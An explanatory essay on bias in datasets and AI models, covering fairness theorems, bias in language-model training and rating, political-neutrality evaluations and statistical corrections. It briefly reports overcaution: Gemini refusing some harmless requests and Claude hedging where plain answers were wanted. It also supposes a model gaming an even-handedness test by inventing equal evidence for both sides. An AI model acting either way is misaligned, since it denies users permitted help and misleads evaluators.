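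The absence of a conflict is also not evidence that the data is sound. If assessors wrongly failed half of the college's competent trainees from group A, both groups' recorded success rates would be 20%. A model could then meet all three of Kleinberg's conditions on the recorded results, even though these were wrong for many people in A. The arrest records behind the COMPAS figures may have a similar fault. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, and that her findings could be misleading if the chance of being caught differs between groups.

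The theorems also do not determine which fairness measure to use. That choice depends partly on whether one believes a recorded gap between groups is real, the same question that underlies the two assumptions Friedler and colleagues described. Someone who doubts the arrest records has reason to doubt both the false positive rates and the predictive values calculated from them.

Lechner and colleagues' work comes closest to the claim that no dataset is free of bias, because it concerns what processing data can achieve. It supports the narrower conclusion that data prepared to be fair for one pool of people and one task may not be fair for another. But they judge a representation by the decisions people could make with it, and explicitly set aside whether a word embedding that places "woman" closer to "nurse" than to "doctor" is biased or faithfully reflects a biased society.

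Finally, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that the COMPAS theorems treat base rates as fixed. People may change their behaviour in response to how a system classifies them, which may change the base rates. If a programme of housing and job support brought group A's reoffending rate down to group B's, calibration and balance would no longer have to conflict.

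## What changes when a model has no single purpose?

A lender can ask whether its records are a good guide to who will repay. The maker of a general-purpose language model has no single outcome to judge its data against, because people use the same model to draft contracts, check symptoms, write jokes and settle arguments about history. The model's target population includes everyone who might use it and everyone they might ask about. Lechner and colleagues used the example of a bank and a landlord to show that data prepared for one task can be unfair for another, and a general-purpose model is used for far more than two tasks.

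A language model has no single kind of label either, because developers usually train it in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, so the label is whatever word the writer used. If a web page gives the wrong date for a battle, that date is still the correct label for predicting the page, even though it would be the wrong answer to a history question. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model to give better answers, and the label is often somebody's opinion of an answer.

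People with a definite purpose can still choose data to suit it. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise discharge notes can test the model on its own notes. But the developer cannot run every test like this in advance, and any bias from training will also affect uses that nobody had in mind.

### What the web leaves out

Pretraining text comes largely from the web, which over-represents some languages, places and periods. English made up about 93% of the words in the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). Even within English, the coverage is uneven. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4, a collection of English web pages filtered by Google researchers from a 2019 crawl. About half the pages were on servers in the United States. Servers in India, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 3.4% as many pages as those in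 the United States. Server location is only a rough guide to where a page was written, since an Indian newspaper may rent space on an American server. The researchers also estimated that 92% of the pages dated from the decade before the crawl.

Filters can add their own bias. C4's makers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. According to Dodge and colleagues, this removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. It also removed many inoffensive pages about gay and lesbian people. The filter may have kept pornography out, as intended, but it created collection bias for anyone who wanted a model that understood how all Americans write. Leading developers now publish little about their training data, so outsiders cannot easily repeat this audit on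 a current model.

Better sampling would not fully solve the problem, because it is unclear what the sample should match. A developer could include each language in proportion to how many people speak it or to how many of its speakers are likely to use the model, and the two mixtures would be very different.

### Human choices in unlabelled data

Pretraining needs no human labellers, but Lao argues that it still involves human judgement, because unlabelled pictures reflect the choices of the people who took and collected them. For example, the DINO family of image models learns without labels. Their accuracy on ImageNet rises as developers add pictures centred on single objects, but drops when the models train on more generic pictures. Most of ImageNet's own pictures are also centred on single objects, so the result may partly reflect people's choice of training pictures that resemble the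 test pictures.

These choices matter more now that one model serves many purposes. In earlier research, a model trained on handwritten digits was used to read digits, so its assumptions had little effect beyond that task. Today researchers start from a few large pretrained models and adapt them to many tasks. Lao found that papers describing their methods as "unsupervised" increasingly relied on such models, and that a handful of model families accounted for much of this use. A bias in how someone chose the original pictures can therefore affect many later systems whose builders never saw those pictures.

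Lao attributes some regularities to geometry or motion rather than human bias. Text has fewer such exceptions because nearly all of it is something a person decided to write.

### Whose opinion of an answer counts?

Post-training introduces judgements more directly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-known early case. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked answers that the model had produced. The developers then trained a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score *r* that predicted the rankings. A common formula for this is

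chance that a rater prefers answer *A* to answer *B* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The scores depend on who does the rating. Suppose that 30 of 40 raters come from a group that prefers answer *A* 80% of the time, and the other ten come from a group that prefers it 20% of the time. Raters then choose *A* 65% of the time overall, so *A* scores about 0.62 higher than *B*, and the language model will learn to favour *A* for everybody. But if the two groups are equally common among users, neither answer is more popular. Collecting more ratings from the same 40 people would not reveal this. Högberg and colleagues quote a warning from InstructGPT's developers that the contractors were "clearly not representative" of everyone who would use the models or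 be affected by them.

A representative panel would correct the collection bias among raters, but measurement bias could remain, because how much people like an answer is only a proxy for how good it is. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their existing views.

Developers now also use models as raters. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", which rewards its Claude models for answers that fit written traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. This method gives the staff who write the traits more influence and contractors less.

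Models are also more consistent raters than people. When grading answers for political balance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. This is evidence of reliability but not of validity, since two models trained on much the same text could agree because they share a slant.

### The same association in different requests

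Contextual bias is also harder to deal with when a model has many uses. Earlier experiments showed language models giving men and women different advice on pay, and developers have good reason to prevent this. But a novelist who asks the same model for a scene in a 1950s typing pool may want nearly all the typists to be women. If developers removed the association between typing and women altogether, the pay advice might improve, but the scene would get worse.

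*Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) gives a starker example. Most writing about human trafficking condemns it, and a model that lost this "bias" for the sake of neutrality could give indefensible advice. Lockwood concludes that neutral systems are impossible and that developers should make biases visible and open to challenge. The example supports the narrower point that some biases are worth keeping, but it does not show that developers should stop trying to remove others.

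### Is political neutrality possible?

Demands for neutrality are strongest in politics. Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no model can fully achieve it. Neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. Moderate views are political positions too, so taking the centre is not neutral. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. An answer's neutrality is also hard to confirm, because its consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know the intentions behind it.

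Keeping a model balanced is also technically difficult. Training text and human raters have their own biases. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer.

Not all of these arguments prove that neutrality is impossible. An answer is not partisan just because no one can confirm that it is neutral, and a model can explain several positions on gun control without endorsing the moderate one. But it has to choose which positions to explain, and people whose views it leaves out can reasonably object. Fisher and colleagues accept that narrower kinds of neutrality may be possible for people who already share certain values.

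They also think neutrality is worth approaching because it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Applies to | Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | People may not get information they need, such as what their rights are |
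| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | Stating the current schools budget may seem to endorse it |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted | The answer may still persuade people |
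| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and similar topics alike | Answers ignore what a particular user wants |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | Users may become more fixed in their views |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | Knowing about a bias does not stop it influencing people |
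| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Some may spread misinformation |

Some of these approaches exclude each other, since a model cannot treat all users alike and also mirror each user's politics. For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings on different kinds of issue, with separate labels for different countries.

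Researchers put several sets of questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1 to find out which techniques models already used for single answers. They decided beforehand that models should directly answer questions about how to vote or about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, refuse harmful requests, and respond to contested political questions with several viewpoints or an openly labelled slant.

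GPT-4o came closest to these targets. It answered 88.6% of the voting questions directly and gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of the political ones. Claude often hedged where the researchers wanted a plain answer, giving several viewpoints on 68.8% of the human rights questions. R1 took a side without saying so on 20.8% of the political questions, and Llama on 8.1%.

All four models are now old, and GPT-4o also sorted the responses, which may have improved its own results. When two people checked a small sample, the agreement rate was 75%. The test recorded only the type of each response, so a list of viewpoints would count as pluralism even if it made one of them sound foolish. The targets were also political judgements, and someone who thinks the Universal Declaration is open to debate would have marked Claude higher.

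### How developers measure even-handedness

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics, such as one request about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had helped equally with both requests, looking for similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would score low if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

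In November 2025 the scores were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The test conditions were not entirely the same, because the Claude models ran with standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none.

The choice of grader also made some difference. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The test covers mainly US politics and single short exchanges, and gives every topic equal weight.

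In October 2026 Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for three newer models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site, which is machine-run, tested two of those models on 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic found them even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. A test this small cannot confirm the 99% score, because a model that was even-handed on 95% of pairs would still get all 36 right about one time in six.

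Comparing a model's two answers only with each other does not check either against the facts, so a model could score well by inventing equally impressive evidence for both sides. If the real evidence strongly favours one side, a model may lose marks for reporting that accurately.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead compares answers with an ideal of objectivity. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side unfairly and refusing without good reason.

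The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than earlier models'. Emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones, produced the most bias. The ideal comes from OpenAI's own rules for its models, and even the reference answers the company wrote to illustrate those rules did not score zero. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that the company never defines "bias" and is really targeting a set of behaviours.

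OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that a tenth of the political responses were biased.

Outside researchers have used other standards. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on a study that compared Swedish parties' positions with about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok departed from it on migration, crime and gender. By Fisher and colleagues' argument, the middle is also a position, and it may differ between Sweden and other countries.

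The design studio Convovo asked models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used its developer interface and that this does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

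An earlier Grok model had scored 96% on Anthropic's test, but the results need not conflict. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still lean heavily towards one when forced to choose. Which result matters more depends on whether a voter wants help understanding the arguments or plans to copy the model's choice.

### US rules on ideological neutrality

The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan, and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives DEI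 (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of an ideological dogma (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Because the ban includes the word "intentionally", it does not clearly cover a slant that a model picks up from web text, which is contextual bias that nobody intended. A developer who tries to correct the slant is acting intentionally, and so is more exposed to the ban.

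The order applies to government purchases, not to what companies sell to the public. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to write both principles into new contracts. Sellers must supply documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also request more detail, including any changes made to satisfy other governments' rules and the results of bias tests that use pairs of political prompts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

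The agencies' rules differed in late 2026. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to. The final version took effect on 19 October. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans ideological judgements, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to keep a model factual and objective. But the government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time. A formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon kept closer to the original. On 20 October it issued templates for enforcing both principles and reminded its buyers that compliance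 was mandatory.

### Should models just report the facts?

Supporters of these rules want models to report facts without adjusting them to suit anyone's idea of a better society. Officials and citizens rely on the answers, and few of them can tell when a developer has altered one. Developers also have no mandate to decide what society should look like. If a user asks what share of chief executives are women, the true figure is more useful than an encouraging one, even if the user wants to change that share.

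Critics question whether the rules would achieve this. The law firm Baker Botts noted that the first draft of the procurement clause gave no standard for separating ideological content from legitimate safety measures. Some US states increasingly require companies to test for bias between demographic groups, and the firm warned that federal officials might treat such testing as ideological. ACT (2026), a technology trade association, asked the government not to penalise the ordinary decisions about training data involved in building any language model. CGP (2026), which represents government contractors, pointed out that most of its members use or adapt other companies' models and cannot guarantee that those models are neutral.

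Chatbots also have no unadjusted version to go back to. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers have to decide what a good answer looks like before the model can give one.

Even when a model's answers are all true, they include some facts and leave out others. At the engineering company described earlier, women earn £6,000 less than men on average, and £3,000 less than men with the same experience. Both figures are correct, but if someone asks how large the pay gap is, an answer that gives only one favours one side in the dispute about what employers should reward. Giving both still leaves the choice of whether to mention childcare.

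The demand for plain facts is strongest when a question has a definite answer. It helps less in deciding which true things to say, and many political complaints about chatbots are about that choice.

### A correction in the wrong place

Google's Gemini chatbot is the best-known example of a model made less accurate by a correction. In February 2024, users found that asking it for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 could produce images of Black and Asian people in uniform. Google stopped the tool from generating images of people and began restoring the feature that August with a new model. The 2025 executive order cited such images, without naming Google, as a reason for its rules.

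Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, may not want them all to be of the same ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The tool had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

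The aim was reasonable for footballers, because many different pictures can answer that request without misrepresenting anything, as with image results for "chief executive". But a request for German soldiers in 1943 refers to a particular population, and the pictures should resemble it. Google's mistake was to apply one correction to both requests, which is easy to do with a tool that has no single purpose.

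*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can tell when to treat groups differently. The researchers wrote about 16,000 questions in eight sets and gave them to ten models. Some questions call for treating groups differently, and others for treating them the same. For example, the US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives men and women the same answer about it is wrong.

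The researchers use two scores. *Difference awareness* is how often the model makes the right distinction between groups when a question calls for one. *Contextual awareness* is the share of the model's distinctions that are warranted. Suppose 100 questions call for a distinction and 100 do not. A model that never distinguishes between groups gets 0% for difference awareness. A model that always distinguishes, and picks the right group whenever there is one, gets 100% for difference awareness but only 50% for contextual awareness.

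Wang and colleagues found that existing methods for reducing bias can backfire on such questions. A model that has learned to ignore group membership may do well on a conventional fairness test and still get the question about the draft wrong.

They separate questions of fact from questions of value because the two need different remedies. The draft question has an answer in law. In another of their examples, calling Muslims terrorists may do more harm than calling girls terrorists because it reinforces a stereotype. A developer who accepts this will want the model to treat the two remarks differently, but cannot confirm that judgement by consulting a statute or dataset.

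## Which corrections work for which kind of bias?

A correction for collection bias changes which cases a model learns from or how much each case counts. A correction for measurement bias changes the recorded features or labels. Both are meant to bring the data closer to facts that someone could in principle check. With contextual bias, the record is already accurate, so any correction replaces a fact with a standard somebody has chosen.

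### Gathering more of the missing cases

When a dataset has too few examples of some group, collecting more sometimes corrects the bias. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained models to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. They varied the share of women in the training images from none to all and tested every model on equal numbers of women and men. The basic model did better on men when men were in the majority, but about equally well on both sexes when women made up 50%, 75% or 95% of the images.

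The models were always most accurate for patients aged 50 or under, even when that group supplied only 5% of the training images and patients over 80 supplied 35%. The researchers ran no significance tests and repeated each set-up only five times, but they conclude that imbalance in the training data causes most of the accuracy gap between the sexes and does not cause the gap between ages. Lesions on older skin may be harder to classify.

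Other studies also disagree about how much balance in the training data matters. Raumanns and colleagues cite a commercial skin-cancer classifier that was trained mostly on images from men but showed no significant difference between the sexes on a balanced test. They also cite a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease that was trained on equal numbers of brain scans from men and women but still did markedly better on women. By contrast, *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) found that a face dataset balanced by combinations of traits, such as race and sex together, gave much more even results than two popular datasets, with slightly lower overall accuracy.

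More examples of a group do not always improve a model's performance on that group. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) tested how well models could infer patients' sex, age and race from images of their tissue. The models identified White patients less accurately than Black patients, even though White patients supplied more training cases. Balancing the training data left the ranking of racial groups by accuracy largely unchanged, and lowered the average score for race only from 0.662 to 0.644, where 0.5 is chance.

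Before they pay for more data, developers can check whether too few records are causing a group's errors. They can train the model on half of the group's records, then on all of them, and see whether the errors for that group fall. If the errors don't fall, more records of the same kind are unlikely to help.

### Weighting the cases one has

When nobody can collect the missing cases, developers can give more weight to similar cases that they do have. A learning algorithm can use the same weights as a survey, dividing each error by that person's chance of selection, *π*:

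weighted error = Σ (error on each example ÷ *π*)

In the earlier example based on Blum and Stangl, an ordinary algorithm rejects 900 applicants from group B because the data contain all 300 who would fail but only 200 of the 600 who would succeed. Each success had a one in three chance of entering the data, so each one in the data should count three times. Rejecting these applicants then produces 600 weighted errors and accepting them produces 300, so the algorithm accepts them.

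This method, called *inverse-probability weighting*, requires known, non-zero chances of selection, as a survey does. The recorded successes must also resemble the missing ones.

Weighting also becomes unreliable when a few cases carry very large weights. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give roughly the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*²

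Suppose a dataset has records for 1,000 people, of which 990 have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 100. Those ten people carry half the total weight, and the effective sample size is only 39. If two of them are ill instead of one, the estimated rate of illness rises by five percentage points. Capping the weights at 20 makes the estimate steadier by increasing the effective sample size to 284, but it also brings back some of the original bias, because the ten people then carry 17% of the weight when they should carry 50%.

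### Correcting wrong labels

Replacing a bad label is the most direct repair for measurement bias, as the relabelled health algorithm showed. If a better label exists for only some cases, developers can use those cases to estimate how often the ordinary label is wrong. Let *a* be the share of true negatives recorded as positive and *b* the share of true positives recorded as negative. Then, for any person,

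true chance = (recorded chance − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)

The college's assessors failed half of group B's competent trainees (*b* = 0.5) and never passed an incompetent one (*a* = 0). A group B trainee who has a 30% chance of a recorded pass, given their features, therefore has a 60% chance of being competent.

The formula assumes that the error rate depends only on a person's group and true label. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, point out that such a correction only moves the cutoff and never changes the order of people within a group. The college should therefore accept members of B whose recorded chance is above 25%, instead of 50%. If the assessors mainly failed trainees with evening jobs, the order would be wrong too, and moving the cutoff would not fix it.

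The correction is also only as accurate as the estimate of *b*. Suppose an independent panel re-marks a random 125 trainees from B and finds that 50 were competent, half of whom the assessors had failed. With only 50 competent trainees to estimate it from, the true value of *b* could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%, so the college's recorded rate of 20% could correspond to a true rate between 31% and 56%.

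Some methods try to correct label bias without a validated sample. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that an unbiased true label exists and that the labeller, though possibly biased, is otherwise trying to be accurate. It reweights the examples without changing their labels. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) instead selects examples whose labels seem trustworthy, which helps only if the wrong labels can be distinguished from the correct ones.

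General-purpose fairness methods can fail when the training labels are biased. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied models that learn to outline objects from training data in which some outlines are wrong. On a dataset of faces, three standard methods, including one that discourages a model from using group membership, brought little or no improvement. Comparing the training labels with clean ones revealed the bias and its direction much more clearly, but developers rarely have clean labels.

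### When only some positives are on record

*Positive-unlabelled learning* is a family of methods for data, such as medical diagnoses, in which a positive label is usually right but a missing one may only mean that nobody has noticed the disease. The standard version assumes that everyone with the disease has the same chance, *c*, of a recorded diagnosis:

true chance of disease = chance of a recorded diagnosis ÷ *c*

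If *c*, the share of people with the disease who have a recorded diagnosis, is 0.8, then a person with a 4% chance of a recorded diagnosis has a 5% chance of the disease. Dividing by *c* corrects an estimate of how common the disease is, but it doesn't help a hospital choose which patients to test, because dividing everyone's chance by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

The assumption also failed when Jeong and colleagues checked it against UK Biobank's blood tests. They sorted people with diabetes-range results into ten groups by how likely a diagnosis was, based on their other records. The share with a recorded diagnosis rose from 20% in the lowest group to 98% in the highest.

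The researchers then let *c* vary with people's features, and the corrected models found more cases of kidney disease and anaemia than uncorrected ones. But they needed the blood tests to estimate *c*, since records alone cannot separate the chance of being ill from the chance of being diagnosed. A developer who has such tests may as well train on them directly. For diabetes and kidney disease, training directly on tests from a random tenth of the participants worked as well as the correction, and for anaemia it worked better.

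### When an extra feature makes a model worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that when the label is a proxy, giving a model every available feature can make its predictions of the true outcome worse. Developers often include every feature because they expect the model to ignore the useless ones.

Suppose that people in two districts commit six offences each on average, and that police make an arrest for half of the offences in the first district and a quarter in the second. One person from each district has two arrests, so they have probably committed about four and eight offences respectively. If each person's future offending falls halfway between their own past and the average, they will commit five and seven offences, leading to 2.5 and 1.75 arrests. A model that uses the district will correctly predict more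 arrests for the person in the first district, but a court that treats this prediction as a measure of danger will wrongly judge that person to be more dangerous. A model that uses only past arrests will rate the two people as equal, which is a smaller error.

In general, let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the recorded one, *Z* the extra feature and *X* the other features. If the model's prediction is linear in *Z*, leaving *Z* out reduces the average squared error on *Y* whenever

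covariance of *Z* and *Y*, given *X*, has the opposite sign to covariance of *Z* and *Y′*, given *X*

If the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice holds and more features help.

A developer can calculate the covariance with *Y′* but not with *Y*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined this problem using 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They had no record of true offending, so they simulated it under various assumptions about how it was related to the place of arrest. Under some assumptions, a model that used only age and past arrests performed better than one that also used location, and under others it performed worse. They could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was right.

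They tested the idea more directly on the data behind the American health algorithm, which include patients' later illnesses as well as their costs. They compared two models that both predicted costs. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had. A developer who cannot replace a bad label can therefore still reduce the damage by choosing features carefully.

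### Synthetic data

That experiment used artificial health records, which Obermeyer's team had released in place of the real ones to protect patients' privacy. The artificial records preserved the statistical relationships in the real data, including the link between race, spending and illness, so researchers could use them to study bias.

The same property makes synthetic data a poor way to correct bias. If a program learns from records in which 20% of group B's trainees are rated competent, about 20% of the B trainees it generates will be rated competent, whether it generates a thousand or a million. If assessors' mistakes caused the low figure, the synthetic records will reproduce them.

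Synthetic data is more promising when a group has correct labels but too few examples. Raumanns and colleagues cite a study by Ktena and others in which generated images made models fairer on tissue slides, chest X-rays and pictures of skin.

### Changing an accurate record

Now suppose that the college's figures are right, and that 400 of 1,000 trainees in group A became competent but only 200 of 1,000 in group B, because B's trainees had less time to practise. A common form of reweighting gives each person the weight

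(share of people in their group × share of people with their outcome) ÷ share of people with both

B's successes then count 1.5 times each and A's count 0.75 times, so both groups have a weighted success rate of 30%. The college could instead count each of B's successes 8/3 times and leave A's records unweighted, which would give both groups a rate of 40%. As with the corrected salaries, the records give no reason to prefer either version.

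Altering labels raises the same problem more directly. To reach 40%, the college would have to relabel 200 of B's failures as competent when they were not. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) describes a tool called FairSMOTE, which balances groups and outcomes and also removes labels it treats as biased. If the record is accurate, any label removed for that reason is correct.

A constraint on decisions leaves the data and the forecasts alone, as when a lender takes more risk on some loans for the sake of fairness. The developer sets a different cutoff for each group:

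accept if the predicted chance is at least ½ + *t*, where *t* depends on the group

According to *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), the right *t* depends on the data, the fairness measure and how much unfairness is tolerable. The data can't determine the last two. This approach at least keeps the fairness standard visible, because anyone can compare the forecast with the decision. If a developer edits the training labels instead, the standard becomes part of the model's forecasts, which no longer show what would probably happen.

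The same mathematics may correct different kinds of bias. Adriaensen and colleagues use one rule template during training to correct measurement bias and at prediction time to correct historical bias. Someone still has to decide which kind of bias they are dealing with. Yeom and Tschantz decline to offer an algorithm for removing disparities because, they argue, it would treat the symptom and might create a model that plainly discriminates in another way. They would instead use a failed fairness test as a reason to investigate.

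### When a fairness constraint recovers the truth

A constraint can correct for bias in the data, not just impose a standard, if the groups are equal but the data make them look different. Blum and Stangl prove this for *equal opportunity*, the requirement that a model accept the same share of each group's successes. Under certain conditions, of the rules that meet this requirement, the one with the fewest errors on the biased data is also the best rule for the unbiased population, so the developer can find it without knowing how biased the data are.

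For example, suppose that group B is a quarter of the population, so that its 900 applicants correspond to 2,700 similar applicants from group A, of whom 1,800 succeed and 900 fail. Rejecting B's applicants would avoid 100 errors in the biased data, but equal opportunity would then require the model to reject A's applicants too, which would add 900 errors. The algorithm therefore accepts both groups, which is correct. The best rule also passes the fairness test on the biased data, because removing or mislabelling B's successes at random does not change the share of B's remaining successes that the rule accepts.

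The theorem assumes that A's data are accurate and that the sample is very large. It also assumes that the best rule accepts the same share of both groups, and that it is wrong about the same share, *η*, of each, with the mistakes spread evenly. Let *r* be B's share of the population, *β*₁ and *β*₀ the chances that B's successes and failures enter the data, and *ν* the share of its recorded successes that labellers turn into failures. Two inequalities must then hold:

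(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)*β*₁(1 − 2*ν*) − *ηβ*₀] > 0

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)*β*₀ − *ηβ*₁(1 − 2*ν*)] > 0

If the first condition fails, the algorithm does better on the biased data by rejecting everyone, and if the second fails, by accepting everyone. Both conditions hold, however severe the bias, when B is no more than a quarter of the population, *η* is below a third, and some correctly labelled successes remain.

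Other repairs are less robust. The table gives Blum and Stangl's results for each. "Yes" means that the repair can recover the best rule under conditions of this kind.

| Repair | Successes missing | Successes mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting to equal success rates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |

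Equalised odds fails on mislabelled data because it also compares false positives. When the best rule accepts a competent person whom the assessors failed, this counts as a false positive in the data, so the rule appears to make more false positives in B than in A. Demographic parity fails when successful people from B are missing from the data, because their absence lowers B's success rate there. If half of each group would succeed and half of B's successes are missing, even a perfect rule accepts 50% of A and only 33% of B in the data.

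### When the conditions fail

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that in Blum and Stangl's setting the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. If B were 80% of the population in the example, only 225 similar applicants would come from A, and rejecting them would add 75 errors. Rejecting everyone would then appear to be the best fair rule on the data. The group that suffers the bias must therefore be small enough, or the bias mild enough, for accurate data about the other group to outweigh it.

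Sharma and Deshpande also relax some of the result's assumptions. It still holds if the best rule is wrong more often about some people than others, as long as it is right more than half the time about each kind of person. It also holds for any population if the model may decline to decide a small share of cases. They are more optimistic about demographic parity too, and give conditions under which it succeeds.

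Favier and colleagues found that a fairness measure can be a poor way to judge success, because a correct model can fail it when the data are biased. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 trainees with high marks and 500 with low marks. In both groups, 80% of those with high marks and 20% of those with low marks are competent, so half are competent overall. The data are complete for A but omit half of B's competent trainees, which leaves 300 people from B with high marks and 450 with low marks. On these data, a model that gives everyone their correct chance of being competent, 80% or 20%, will average 50% for A and 44% for B. It therefore fails a test of equal average predictions, and forcing it to pass would make it wrong.

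Data can sometimes rule out an assumed history of bias. In one invented dataset, every man with a doctorate is recorded as successful and no man with only a bachelor's degree is. Random labelling mistakes about men would have produced exceptions to this pattern, so the men's recorded success rate of 71% must be right. Two thirds of the women with doctorates are recorded as successful, so random mistakes can have hidden at most a third of women's successes. The women's true success rate is then at most 41%, compared with the recorded 27%. Random mislabelling of equally successful groups therefore cannot explain these figures. But data that fit an assumed history generally fit many versions of it, as the college's records did, and each version calls for different cutoffs.

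### Does fairness cost accuracy?

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* repeats the standard view that fairness constraints generally make a model less accurate. Favier and colleagues call this trade-off false because researchers measure accuracy on data they believe to be biased.

Blum and Stangl's theorem shows that the constraint can appear to reduce accuracy while improving it. For B's 900 applicants, the constraint seems to add 100 errors when measured on the biased data but actually prevents 300, so even a lender that cared only about profit would want it.

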